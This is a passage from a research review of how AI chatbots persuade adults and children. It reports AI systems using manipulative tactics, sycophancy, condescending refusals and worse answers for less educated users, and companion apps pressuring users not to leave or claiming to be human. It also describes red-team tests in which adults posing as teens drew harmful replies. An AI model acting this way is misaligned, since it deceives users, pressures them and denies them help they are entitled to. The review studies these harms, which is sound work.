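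People who saw the stronger message wrote more and argued more in the conversation. Because people were randomly assigned to see the message, this is good evidence that believing a chatbot has taken sides makes people resist it. Resistance isn't always a benefit, however. ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, so the people who resisted were more likely to keep a mistaken view.

The message worked about equally well regardless of how much people trusted AI or how much they thought they knew about the topic. This doesn't show whether people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in the first place. They seemed to be in the eight-week field experiment, but the difference could have been due to chance.

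None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI literacy. A better test is to teach a randomly chosen group of participants about AI, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

### The Google DeepMind experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested people in a wider range of places and situations. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on money and one on health.

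The researchers randomly divided people into three groups of roughly equal size. One group read a set of one-sided cards. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive or invent facts. The third talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative tactics.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then gave them two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. In the other experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser and put part of a bonus towards their chosen investment or food supplement.

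The table gives percentages calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' counts for all three countries combined. The figures for changing sides include only people who at first opposed the cards' or the model's goal.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
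| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Money: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Money: invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to Gemini changed people's opinions more often than their actions. On policy, it raised the share of people who changed sides by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the share who signed the petition by only 5 to 7 points. The increase in donations could be due to chance. People may be more willing to change their answer on a slider than to give up even a small sum of money.

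The size of Gemini's advantage also depends on how persuasive the cards were. In the health experiments, the cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, and they changed more minds than the cards on money or policy. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. A result about investment advice therefore may not hold for medical advice.

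Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made little difference on policy. The instruction raised the share of replies containing at least one such tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance. The instruction made more difference on health, where 55% of people changed sides, compared with 41% without it.

Fear and guilt were among the most common tactics in the policy conversations, but people were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini used them. People were more likely to change their beliefs when it blamed another group or cast doubt on their sources of information, such as the news. These are only correlations, and Gemini might have used guilt because a person was already resisting.

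The counts of tactics are also approximate, because another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult cases.

### What the difference between countries shows

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to sign petitions, ask for health advice and give up money, but less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held.

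These figures don't show that people in India are more susceptible to AI, because Akbulut and colleagues compared countries using all three groups combined, including the third of participants who only read cards. A country where people readily sign petitions would stand out in this comparison even if nobody there had talked to a chatbot.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. In country A, 40% of people sign a petition after reading cards and 45% after talking to a model. In country B, 20% sign after reading the cards and 35% after talking to the model. If two-thirds of participants in each country talk to the model and the rest read the cards, about 43% sign overall in country A and 30% in country B. Country A looks more persuadable, but the model added only 5 percentage points there, compared with 15 in country B.

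To measure susceptibility, researchers would have to compare the model's advantage over the cards in each country. Even that comparison would be imperfect here because Indian participants also discussed different policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with a single cash payment, and different investment funds. Their bonus in the policy experiments was 180 rupees (roughly $2), compared with $3 in the US and £3 in the UK.

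The results still support Akbulut and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that an experiment in one country may not predict what happens in another. This is a reason to be cautious about applying American and British results to people under authoritarian rule, though it doesn't show whether those results would overstate or understate the effect there. India has competitive elections, so its results may not apply to people under authoritarian rule either.

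### When some users get worse answers

People can also end up more misinformed because a model gives them worse answers, even if they are no easier to persuade. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. Before each question, they added a short biography of the supposed user, varying the person's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

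All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when a biography suggested that the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker than when there was no biography. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users could be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography, even though it gave other users the answers to some of the questions it refused. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including nuclear power, women's health and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude said a question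 seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

One possible cause is training models on people's ratings. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happened to real users. Few people begin a question with their biography, and models wrote many of the biographies used, which may have made them caricatures. The models also date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The risk could still grow as chatbots store more details about their users between conversations. If two women ask about the same myth and only one gets the correct answer, the other may be misinformed despite being just as careful.

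### Why results for subgroups are fragile

Most persuasion experiments have enough participants to measure an average effect but too few to compare groups. Suppose 40 of an experiment's 400 participants are over 65. Half of each age group talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot moves the older people by 12 points and everyone else by 6, so it seems twice as persuasive with older people, but only 20 of them talked to each chatbot.

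But the figure for older people compares only 20 people with another 20. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so older people might move anywhere from 7 points less to 19 points more than everyone else. Researchers would need about 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 6 points, and about 1,400 for the same chance of detecting a 6-point gap between two equally large age groups.

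If researchers test ten unrelated traits that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Jones and colleagues adjusted for this risk when they tested the ten parts of their susceptibility questionnaire. Only need for cognition remained significant, and only for changes in confidence. Its link with whether people changed their answer narrowly missed the usual threshold.

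Fan and colleagues collected about 8,000 ratings, but these came from only about 200 people, who each gave 40. The comparisons between groups treated every rating as independent, so one unusually suspicious 70-year-old would count 40 times. This makes the result for older people look more certain than it is.

Akbulut and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking participants to rate their own abilities, such as how skilfully they used AI in their daily work, so confident people could score well without knowing much. They gave these ratings after the experiment, so a good or bad conversation with Gemini could also have changed how skilled they felt.

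The people who know least about AI are the least likely to take part in these studies. Three of Jones and colleagues' four samples were students at one American university, and the fourth came from a website for paid studies. Tully and colleagues' undergraduates typically got 18 of the 25 questions right, so a low scorer in that group might be about average elsewhere. Someone who struggles to read and relies on a voice assistant is unlikely to appear in any of these samples.

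## Experiments on whom children believe

No published randomised experiment appears to have compared how much a language model changes the views of people under 18 with how much it changes those of adults. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults for the levers experiments, as did other large studies of AI persuasion. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) describes a trial of whether chatbots affect parents' plans to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, but the children did not take part.

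Some of the reasons are ethical. A seven-year-old can't give informed consent to being misled, and she might keep believing a falsehood even after the researchers explain the deception. Researchers hesitate even over milder deception. For *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) needed someone to give children bad advice, and they used an adult because they thought it would be unethical to train another child to do it.

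Experiments with children also face practical obstacles. Websites that supply paid participants generally accept only adults, and young children find a hundred-point scale hard to use. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, gave 6- to 9-year-olds a four-point scale and had them practise by rating candy, dog food and carrots. Their three studies included 287 children in total, and comparing how far children and adults change their minds would probably take many more.

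The closest evidence comes from experiments on whom children believe when they hear something new. Most of these used robots, dolls or voice assistants with prepared lines, not language models.

### How young children treat a speaker who makes mistakes

In a typical selective-trust trial, a four-year-old girl sits opposite a robot. An experimenter shows them a ball, which the robot calls a book, and then several more familiar objects, which the robot also misnames. Next, the experimenter brings out an object the girl has never seen, and the robot gives it a made-up name. The experimenter then asks the girl what the object is called. If she repeats the robot's word, she has trusted the robot despite its mistakes. Other children see the robot name the familiar objects correctly, or see a person in its place.

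In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) used this method with 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. Each child met either a small humanoid robot or a woman who copied the robot's movements. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate woman. But children under about four and a half trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate woman, while older children distrusted both about equally.

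Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar result in an experiment with 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over four. They randomly assigned each child to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted people, even those who had just made mistakes.

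So young children often hold a mistake against a machine more than against a person. One explanation, from the summary of the Singapore experiment in *Robots vs. humans* (2023), is that younger children rely more on who is speaking and older children more on what the speaker knows. A three-year-old may also assume that an adult who calls a ball a book is joking.

*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found that three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot. *The Epistemic Trust of 3- to 6-Year-Olds in Digital Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that both children and adults stopped trusting inaccurate voice assistants, though three-year-olds paid less attention to accuracy.

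PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, however, reports an experiment in which children preferred to trust the robot. They watched videos online instead of meeting the robot, and its novelty may have appealed to them. The finding that children treat machines more harshly than people therefore seems fairly reliable for preschoolers who meet an informant in person, but less reliable in other settings.

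### Why the same habit may not protect them from a chatbot

These experiments work because the child already knows what a ball is and can tell when a speaker names it wrongly. A current chatbot will seldom call a ball a book, so a four-year-old may never catch it making a mistake. If she trusts speakers who have been right before, she will have good reason to trust the chatbot about animals, and may then trust it about things she can't check. Trusting speakers who have been accurate, which seems to protect children in the laboratory, could therefore make her easier to mislead.

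Accuracy is also a poor guide to intentions. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* describes a field experiment in which strangers tried to get children aged 3 to 6 to leave with them. Most of the 5- and 6-year-olds refused if the stranger had told them something inaccurate, and accuracy influenced them more than it influenced the younger children. Their suspicion was sensible, but a stranger with bad intentions can still say many true things, and so can a chatbot instructed to sell something.

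Learning a word also differs from being persuaded because the child usually has no earlier opinion about the name of a strange object. The robot gives her no reasons, and she can't object and hear a reply. The results are therefore better evidence of whether children will accept a new fact than of whether a chatbot could change their minds about a friend or a rule.

Li and colleagues found that both children and adults were more inclined to ask voice assistants about nature than about social matters. That might limit a chatbot's influence over a child's friendships, but findings about voice assistants that answer one question at a time are weak evidence about chatbots that ask a child how her day went.

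Findings about a speaker's manner may apply to chatbots better than other findings from these experiments, because chatbots usually sound sure of themselves. According to *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (Shimek, 2026), younger children tend to prefer learning facts from a confident person, even one who has been wrong before. By about eight, children start to consider the topic, and may, for example, take hesitation over a moral dilemma as a sign of careful thought. The research was on human speakers, but Rachel Severson, one of the psychologists who did it, considers it especially important now that children talk to confident-sounding chatbots.

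### Yielding to fit in

A child can repeat a robot's answer without believing it, in order to be accepted. Psychologists call this normative influence. Under informational influence, people change their answer because they think others know better. The difference matters for persuasion because someone who was only fitting in may go back to her own view once she is alone.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants looked at a line on a screen and said which of three other lines had the same length. Some answered alone, while others answered after three small robots that all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials.

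The 60 adults took the test alone, with robots or with three people who gave the same wrong answers. Those with people made more mistakes than those alone, but those with robots did not. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with robots made more mistakes than those alone on the trials where the robots were wrong, but not on the other six, so the excitement of meeting robots can't explain the result.

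When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. The children also gave many correct answers, so they followed the robots less than 74% of the time. No child took the test with human companions, so the experiment doesn't show whether children yield more to robots than to other children. Vollmer and colleagues analysed adults and children separately, which makes it hard to tell how much larger the effect on children was.

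Researchers usually treat the line test as a measure of fitting in, because the right answer is easy to see. This is less certain with children. Vollmer and colleagues did not know how well the participants thought the robots could see, and an eight-year-old might well believe that a robot can measure a line better than she can. She might also have thought that the adult who introduced the robots approved of their answers. Asking the children again in private would have helped separate these explanations.

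Most chatbots talk to a child one-on-one, not as part of a unanimous group. *My Doll Says It's OK* tested something closer to this. Williams and colleagues asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five kinds of behaviour were "OK", including hitting another child and standing up during story time. The children then answered again, either on their own or after hearing a talking doll or an adult say that everything was OK. A researcher controlled the doll's speech through a phone.

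Both the doll and the adult got children to change some answers from "not OK" to "OK". The adult mainly changed answers about social conventions, such as standing during story time, while the doll had a detectable effect only on the moral questions about hitting and teasing. This difference may be due to chance, since only 12 children were in the doll's group. Some children may also have been playing with the doll to see how it would react.

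The doll had much less success in getting children to do something. An experimenter left 31 of the children with a box and told them not to look inside. Either the doll or the adult then encouraged them to open it. Eight opened it early, six of them with the adult. One boy told the doll it was "being very naughty" and moved the box out of the way. He seems to have seen the doll as a younger child who hadn't learned the rules. Children might respond differently to a chatbot that sounds like an adult.

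Older children don't always follow robots either. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 Italian students aged 9 to 14 mimed actions in groups of four, led by a robot. When the robot mimed an action oddly, for example by flying like a gliding plane instead of flapping its arms, most students ignored it and copied each other. They had all learned to program this kind of robot at school, which may have made it less impressive. Unlike a child alone with a chatbot, they also had friends to copy.

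### Yielding because the machine seems to know

Teenagers can give up a right answer when a machine argues well for a wrong one. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students, with an average age of 16.5, solve a three-part geometry problem with a robot. The first two parts went smoothly, but in the third the robot claimed that one angle was four times another, when it was only twice as large. The students had recently studied the rule, and all had already given evidence for the right answer.

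Three students accepted the wrong answer immediately, 11 more accepted it after a debate in which the robot could give up to six arguments, and eight never accepted it. A researcher secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared list, so the robot was as fluent as a chatbot but could not invent new arguments.

The researchers wanted to study informational influence, so they avoided appeals to authority or to what other students had said. Students also seemed to trust the robot's mathematics more, and their own answer less, as the debate went on, which suggests that many were really persuaded. But the robot ended by asking which answer they should agree on, so a student who was tired of arguing could have given in while still thinking the robot's answer was wrong.

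It isn't clear that adults would have done better. About 64% of these Swedish students ended up with the wrong answer after working with a robot that had been reliable until the last part. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a similar share of university students, 67%, gave up a right answer in favour of one from a previously reliable model. The tasks differ too much for a real comparison, and the Swedish students were volunteers from a single class, 19 of them male. Still, the results don't suggest that 16-year-olds are much easier to mislead than young adults.

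In *Deception detection in educational AI*, by Salem and Sumi (2024), younger teenagers also had trouble recognising false information. A robot gave ten short lessons, eight of them deceptive, to 22 Japanese students aged 14 and 15. One lesson described Suriname, a tropical country, as a cold place where people eat penguins for dinner. The robot deceived most of the students, though it was less deceptive with an anime face than with a realistic human one.

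Although the paper is about generative AI, the researchers wrote the lessons themselves. The students could only listen, in a school setting where people normally expect a teacher to tell the truth. The experiment had no adult group, and many adults might not know much about Suriname either. It shows that teenagers can believe absurd claims from a robot teacher, but not that they would be more likely than adults to believe a chatbot's false claims.

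Its ethical arrangements also show why such studies tend to be small and mild. The researchers chose falsehoods that wouldn't lead to dangerous behaviour and explained the deception afterwards. They judged the experiment safe, so they obtained consent from the school and the students but not from parents. The same reasoning could not justify testing whether a chatbot could talk a 14-year-old into a harmful diet.

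### What children think a chatbot is

Studies with real language models have mostly examined how children understand and treat chatbots, not whether chatbots change children's minds. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, in which people under 18 used such a chatbot. Human-like characters, supportive conversation and help that adapted to the child all encouraged children to anthropomorphize the chatbot, or attribute human thoughts, feelings or intentions to it. Non-human characters did too, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't need a face or a robot's body for a child to treat it socially.

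The review also describes a "dual consciousness", in which children treat a chatbot as both a machine and something like a person. A ten-year-old might explain that the chatbot is a computer program and then worry about hurting its feelings. Asking children whether a chatbot is alive may therefore be a poor way to find out how much it can influence them.

The evidence is less clear on whether treating a machine as human makes it more persuasive. The human face deceived the Japanese students more easily, and Geng and colleagues found that children's beliefs about whether a voice assistant could act for itself helped explain how much they trusted it. But in the doll experiment, children's ratings of the doll's intelligence, truthfulness and resemblance to a person were not clearly linked to whether they changed their answers. One boy said afterwards that the doll always told the truth, although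 he had never agreed with it and had scolded it repeatedly.

Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, asked children to build chatbots instead of just judging them. The 115 participants (76 aged 8 to 9, 24 aged 10 to 13 and 15 aged 14 to 18) made 119 chatbots. They could choose, for instance, whether a chatbot stated its answers firmly or admitted doubt. The 10- to 13-year-olds made their chatbots sound more confident than the 14- to 18-year-olds did, but these groups are too small to establish a reliable age difference.

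Some children deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. That reasoning makes some sense for the children, who knew what their own chatbots were for, but someone using another person's chatbot may not know its purpose and could be misled. The older students thought more about whether a chatbot was open about its limits, which is closer to what a user needs.

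A convincing explanation can also hide a mistake. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. Children are unfamiliar with more subjects than adults are, and the same paper reports that they are more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar ones. Adults had similar trouble with convincing explanations in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, so age doesn't fully explain the problem.

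### Which abilities matter at different ages

To resist a misleading chatbot, a child needs to recognise that it may be trying to persuade her, check its claims, and understand that a fluent speaker may neither know nor care whether what they say is true. These abilities develop at different times, and a child who has one may not use it.

Children aged about three to five can lose trust in a speaker who gets familiar things wrong, but they are much less able to work out why someone might want them to believe something. Research on television advertising suggests that most children can tell an advertisement from a programme by about five, but only understand some years later that advertisements are meant to sell them something. Advertising is harder for them to recognise from a chatbot than on television, because a chatbot can recommend a toy in the middle of a story. Children this young usually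 check a claim by asking an adult.

Between about six and nine, children get better at judging what a speaker is likely to know. In the experiments by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, children saw identical-looking robots. One was described as able to think and remember, another as able to feel happy or sad, and a third as able to get hungry or tired. Children began to rate the robots clearly differently between the ages of seven and eight, and the differences grew with age. For facts, they chose the robot that could think over the one with feelings. That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a company could make a chatbot more believable to children by describing it as a thinking machine.

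By this age many children also understand that advertisements are meant to sell things, but they often fail to apply that knowledge unless someone reminds them. A nine-year-old who knows what an advertisement is may not wonder whether she is seeing one when her favourite character recommends something. The line experiment suggests that she might also give up an answer she can see is right.

From about age ten, children are better able to compare sources, but they need to know whether those sources are independent. If three apps run on the same model, three identical answers are little better evidence than one. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* notes that it is unclear how well young children recognise when informants depend on each other. Many adults probably don't think about this when they check one chatbot against another.

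Older children can be more willing than younger ones to believe machines, so vulnerability doesn't simply fall with age. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which older children were less influenced by how human a machine seemed but more likely to trust its information. Pusceddu and colleagues cite an experiment in which three-year-olds preferred to trust a human, while seven-year-olds preferred to trust a robot. Yet Ozturk and colleagues also cite evidence that school-age children are more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults are, and become more so as they get older. These findings are compatible if older children expect machines to be right but quickly change their minds when they notice mistakes, in which case the mistakes they can't notice would be the most dangerous.

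Teenagers can understand the reasons for caution and still be influenced. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) tested 113 adolescents with an average age of about 17. They inflated a virtual balloon for points that they would lose if it burst. Those told to be careful by an on-screen character pumped about 10% less than when they played alone. Encouragement to take risks made no detectable difference, and the character's appearance, robot or human, did not seem to matter. The experiment had no adult group, so it can't show whether teenagers are unusually responsive. An earlier study found that a robot could encourage university students to take more risks.

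González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that students who use conversational AI more often may find it harder to resist a robot's wrong answers, though they offer this only as a hypothesis for larger studies to test. If they are right, a 16-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every day could be easier to persuade than a classmate who rarely uses one, even if both know that the chatbot is a program.

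## Evidence from children's use of deployed chatbots

The robots and dolls in those experiments talked to each child for a few minutes. Many children now talk to chatbots every day about subjects they choose. Surveys, tests of the apps and court records describe this use in some detail, but they seldom show whether a chatbot changed a child's mind.

### How many children use chatbots, and how far they trust them

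Children in the UK are more likely than adults to use chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the children who were online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety group. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives that figure for 11- to 17-year-olds only, and puts adults at 64%. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% used them daily.

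About 53% of these users turned to chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. In a class of 30, that would be about two children who use one for company. The true number could be higher, because a girl who asks a chatbot why her friend has stopped speaking to her may not think of that as company.

Chatbot use is also common among children elsewhere. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites an Irish survey in which 55% of 8- to 12-year-olds and 76% of 12- to 15-year-olds used chatbots. It also cites the Pew Research Center's finding that about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 gets news from chatbots. Getting news is the use closest to the political conversations in the adult experiments.

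There is less evidence on trust. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. Half distrusted the information and advice that companions gave, and about a quarter trusted it quite a bit or completely. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were somewhat more likely to trust it (27%) than those aged 15 to 17 (20%). Yet a third of those who used companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person.

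People who say they distrust a chatbot can still be influenced by it, as the experiments with university students showed. Teenagers may also doubt a companion's facts while feeling that it understands them. McStay and Bakir's 2026 report with the Emotional AI Lab, *Do AI Companions Understand? Most UK Teens Say Yes*, covers this.

### How a relationship can influence a child

In the adult experiments, models seemed to persuade mainly by making many claims, which the listener could at least try to check. A companion chatbot can influence someone without arguing for anything. If a 13-year-old tells one that her best friend is ignoring her on purpose, it might reply that she deserves better and that it will always be there for her. That reply gives her no evidence about the friend, but it may make her surer of her suspicion and less inclined to ask the friend about it.

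Part of the influence in this example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they say. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research that traces it to training on what users prefer. Sycophancy leaves people with the view they started with and makes them harder to correct. Most persuasion experiments would miss this effect, because they measure whether people move towards a view they didn't hold.

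Another part is that a child may become attached to an AI companion both because it comforts her and because it seems to need comfort. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026) describes a 2026 paper in which De Freitas calls this "caregiving system capture". The idea is still a proposal, but it seems plausible given how children fussed over Tamagotchis, which were simple virtual pets.

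These habits also appear in chatbots that aren't sold as companions. A user can go from asking for homework help to confiding in the chatbot within one conversation. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), prepared for Virginia's legislature, argues that policy shouldn't separate "AI companions" from ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship. It attributes the risks to the underlying models and to design features such as sycophancy.

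The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested how far chatbots go along with hateful beliefs. It held 180 conversations of up to ten prompts each with ten AI systems, on themes of antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The chatbots mostly reinforced conspiracy theories rather than encouraging violence. The tests did not measure whether teenagers would come to believe what the chatbots said.

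Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, raises a similar worry about long conversations. According to a summary by Children of the Digital Age, the danger may lie in how an interaction develops over time rather than in any single message. A child who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel might gradually stop talking to the friends involved, even if every reply is harmless. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens, and the paper doesn't establish how much chatbots change children's behaviour in this way. For evidence of emotional pressure, Ofcom draws on work by De Freitas and colleagues, whose participants were adults.

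### Pressure to stay at the moment of goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave, so the researchers tested how companion apps respond to it.

Researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read each reply to the goodbye and looked for six tactics, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language suggesting that the user couldn't leave without permission. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses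 on wellbeing, used none of the tactics.

The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. It is less clear whether the other companies intended their apps to use them. Several of the apps let users create their own characters, and a model playing a jealous vampire may beg a user to stay because such characters do that in fiction. But companies that earn money from advertisements and subscriptions have little reason to discourage this behavior.

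To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
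| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the person hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the person | 42 | 0.9 |

The hint produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the polite goodbye, but it kept people for only about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the more controlling replies made people angry enough to answer back. People didn't seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

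Another experiment found that such tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. Few people complained about the hint, so a company could keep people longest by using one of the tactics they resent least.

No children took part, so the results could understate or overstate the effect on them. Guilt did not explain why any of the adults stayed, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected, because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. A ten-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months might feel very guilty, or she might close the app when her mother calls her to dinner. These replies are a clear case of process harm because they pressure users to reverse a decision they have already made. The outcome harm from one goodbye is probably slight, but the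 cumulative harm could be serious for a child who loses an hour of sleep every night.

### Tests by adults posing as children

Exposing children to harmful replies would be unethical, so researchers can instead test chatbots through accounts opened in a child's name. In 2025, the campaign groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults spend 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to teenagers. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, and 173 involved emotional manipulation or attempts to make the user dependent. The groups counted incidents per hour, so their results don't show what share of replies was harmful.

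Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT in 2025 and asked about self-harm, dieting and drugs. They then asked 60 such questions repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

Neither figure shows how often an ordinary child encounters such replies. The researchers asked ChatGPT for things it should refuse, so the 53% measures how easily its safeguards fail. A chatbot that answers a dangerous question hasn't necessarily persuaded the child, who may already have made up her mind. The hours of conversation on Character.AI are better evidence about persuasion, because the characters themselves sometimes pushed for secrecy or closeness. But adult testers may steer a conversation differently from a real 13-year-old.

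Both tests are also more than a year old, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. That rule protects only children whose age the company knows. For an article in *The Ticker Tape* in November 2026, Phillips asked characters on the site whether they were human. One said yes, and a character playing Oscar Wilde replied "I am quite human, I assure you". A nine-year-old who half-believes that the chatbot has feelings might not recognise this as a performance, as an adult would, and the claim that it feels pain could make her more reluctant to leave.

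### What young people say they get from Character.AI

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) analysed what 4,172 users of Character.AI's official Discord server, an online discussion forum, wrote to each other. This evidence comes from users themselves rather than from adults testing the app for harm, who tend to find it. Half of the users were aged 13 to 17, 62% were female or non-binary, and 59% had created their own characters.

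Blake and colleagues describe three reasons young people used the characters: to calm down or feel better, which the researchers call restoration; to experiment with stories and games; and to try out who they might want to be. They sort the characters into seven types: Soother, Narrator, Trickster, Icon, Dark Soul, Proxy and Mirror. They also cite earlier findings that young people often treat a chatbot as a game, an interactive diary or a way of coping, rather than as a best friend.

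This matters for judging the tests, because classifiers can mistake play for harmful content. Blake and colleagues mention classifiers that frequently labelled Dungeons & Dragons role-play as harmful. A villain who forbids the hero to leave the castle uses nearly the same words as a companion chatbot that tells a lonely user not to log off, so someone reading the transcript needs to know whether the user has stopped playing.

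The study can't show how common these benefits are. People who join an official forum to swap characters are probably keener than most users, and those who had a miserable experience may have deleted the app. Forum members may also leave out what they would be embarrassed to admit. The company's figures suggest heavy use. It reported an average of 75 minutes a day on the site and said that over half of its users belonged to Generation Z or younger. But Generation Z includes people in their twenties, so this average doesn't describe children specifically.

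Play can also turn into conversations about deeply personal problems. Blake and colleagues point out that this happened to the boy at the centre of the best-known lawsuit against Character.AI, who was role-playing a character in a fantasy story rather than talking to a character built to be a psychologist.

### The lawsuits and the bankruptcy

That boy was Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google in a Florida federal court that October. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful dependence on a character from *Game of Thrones* and had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. The companies denied liability.

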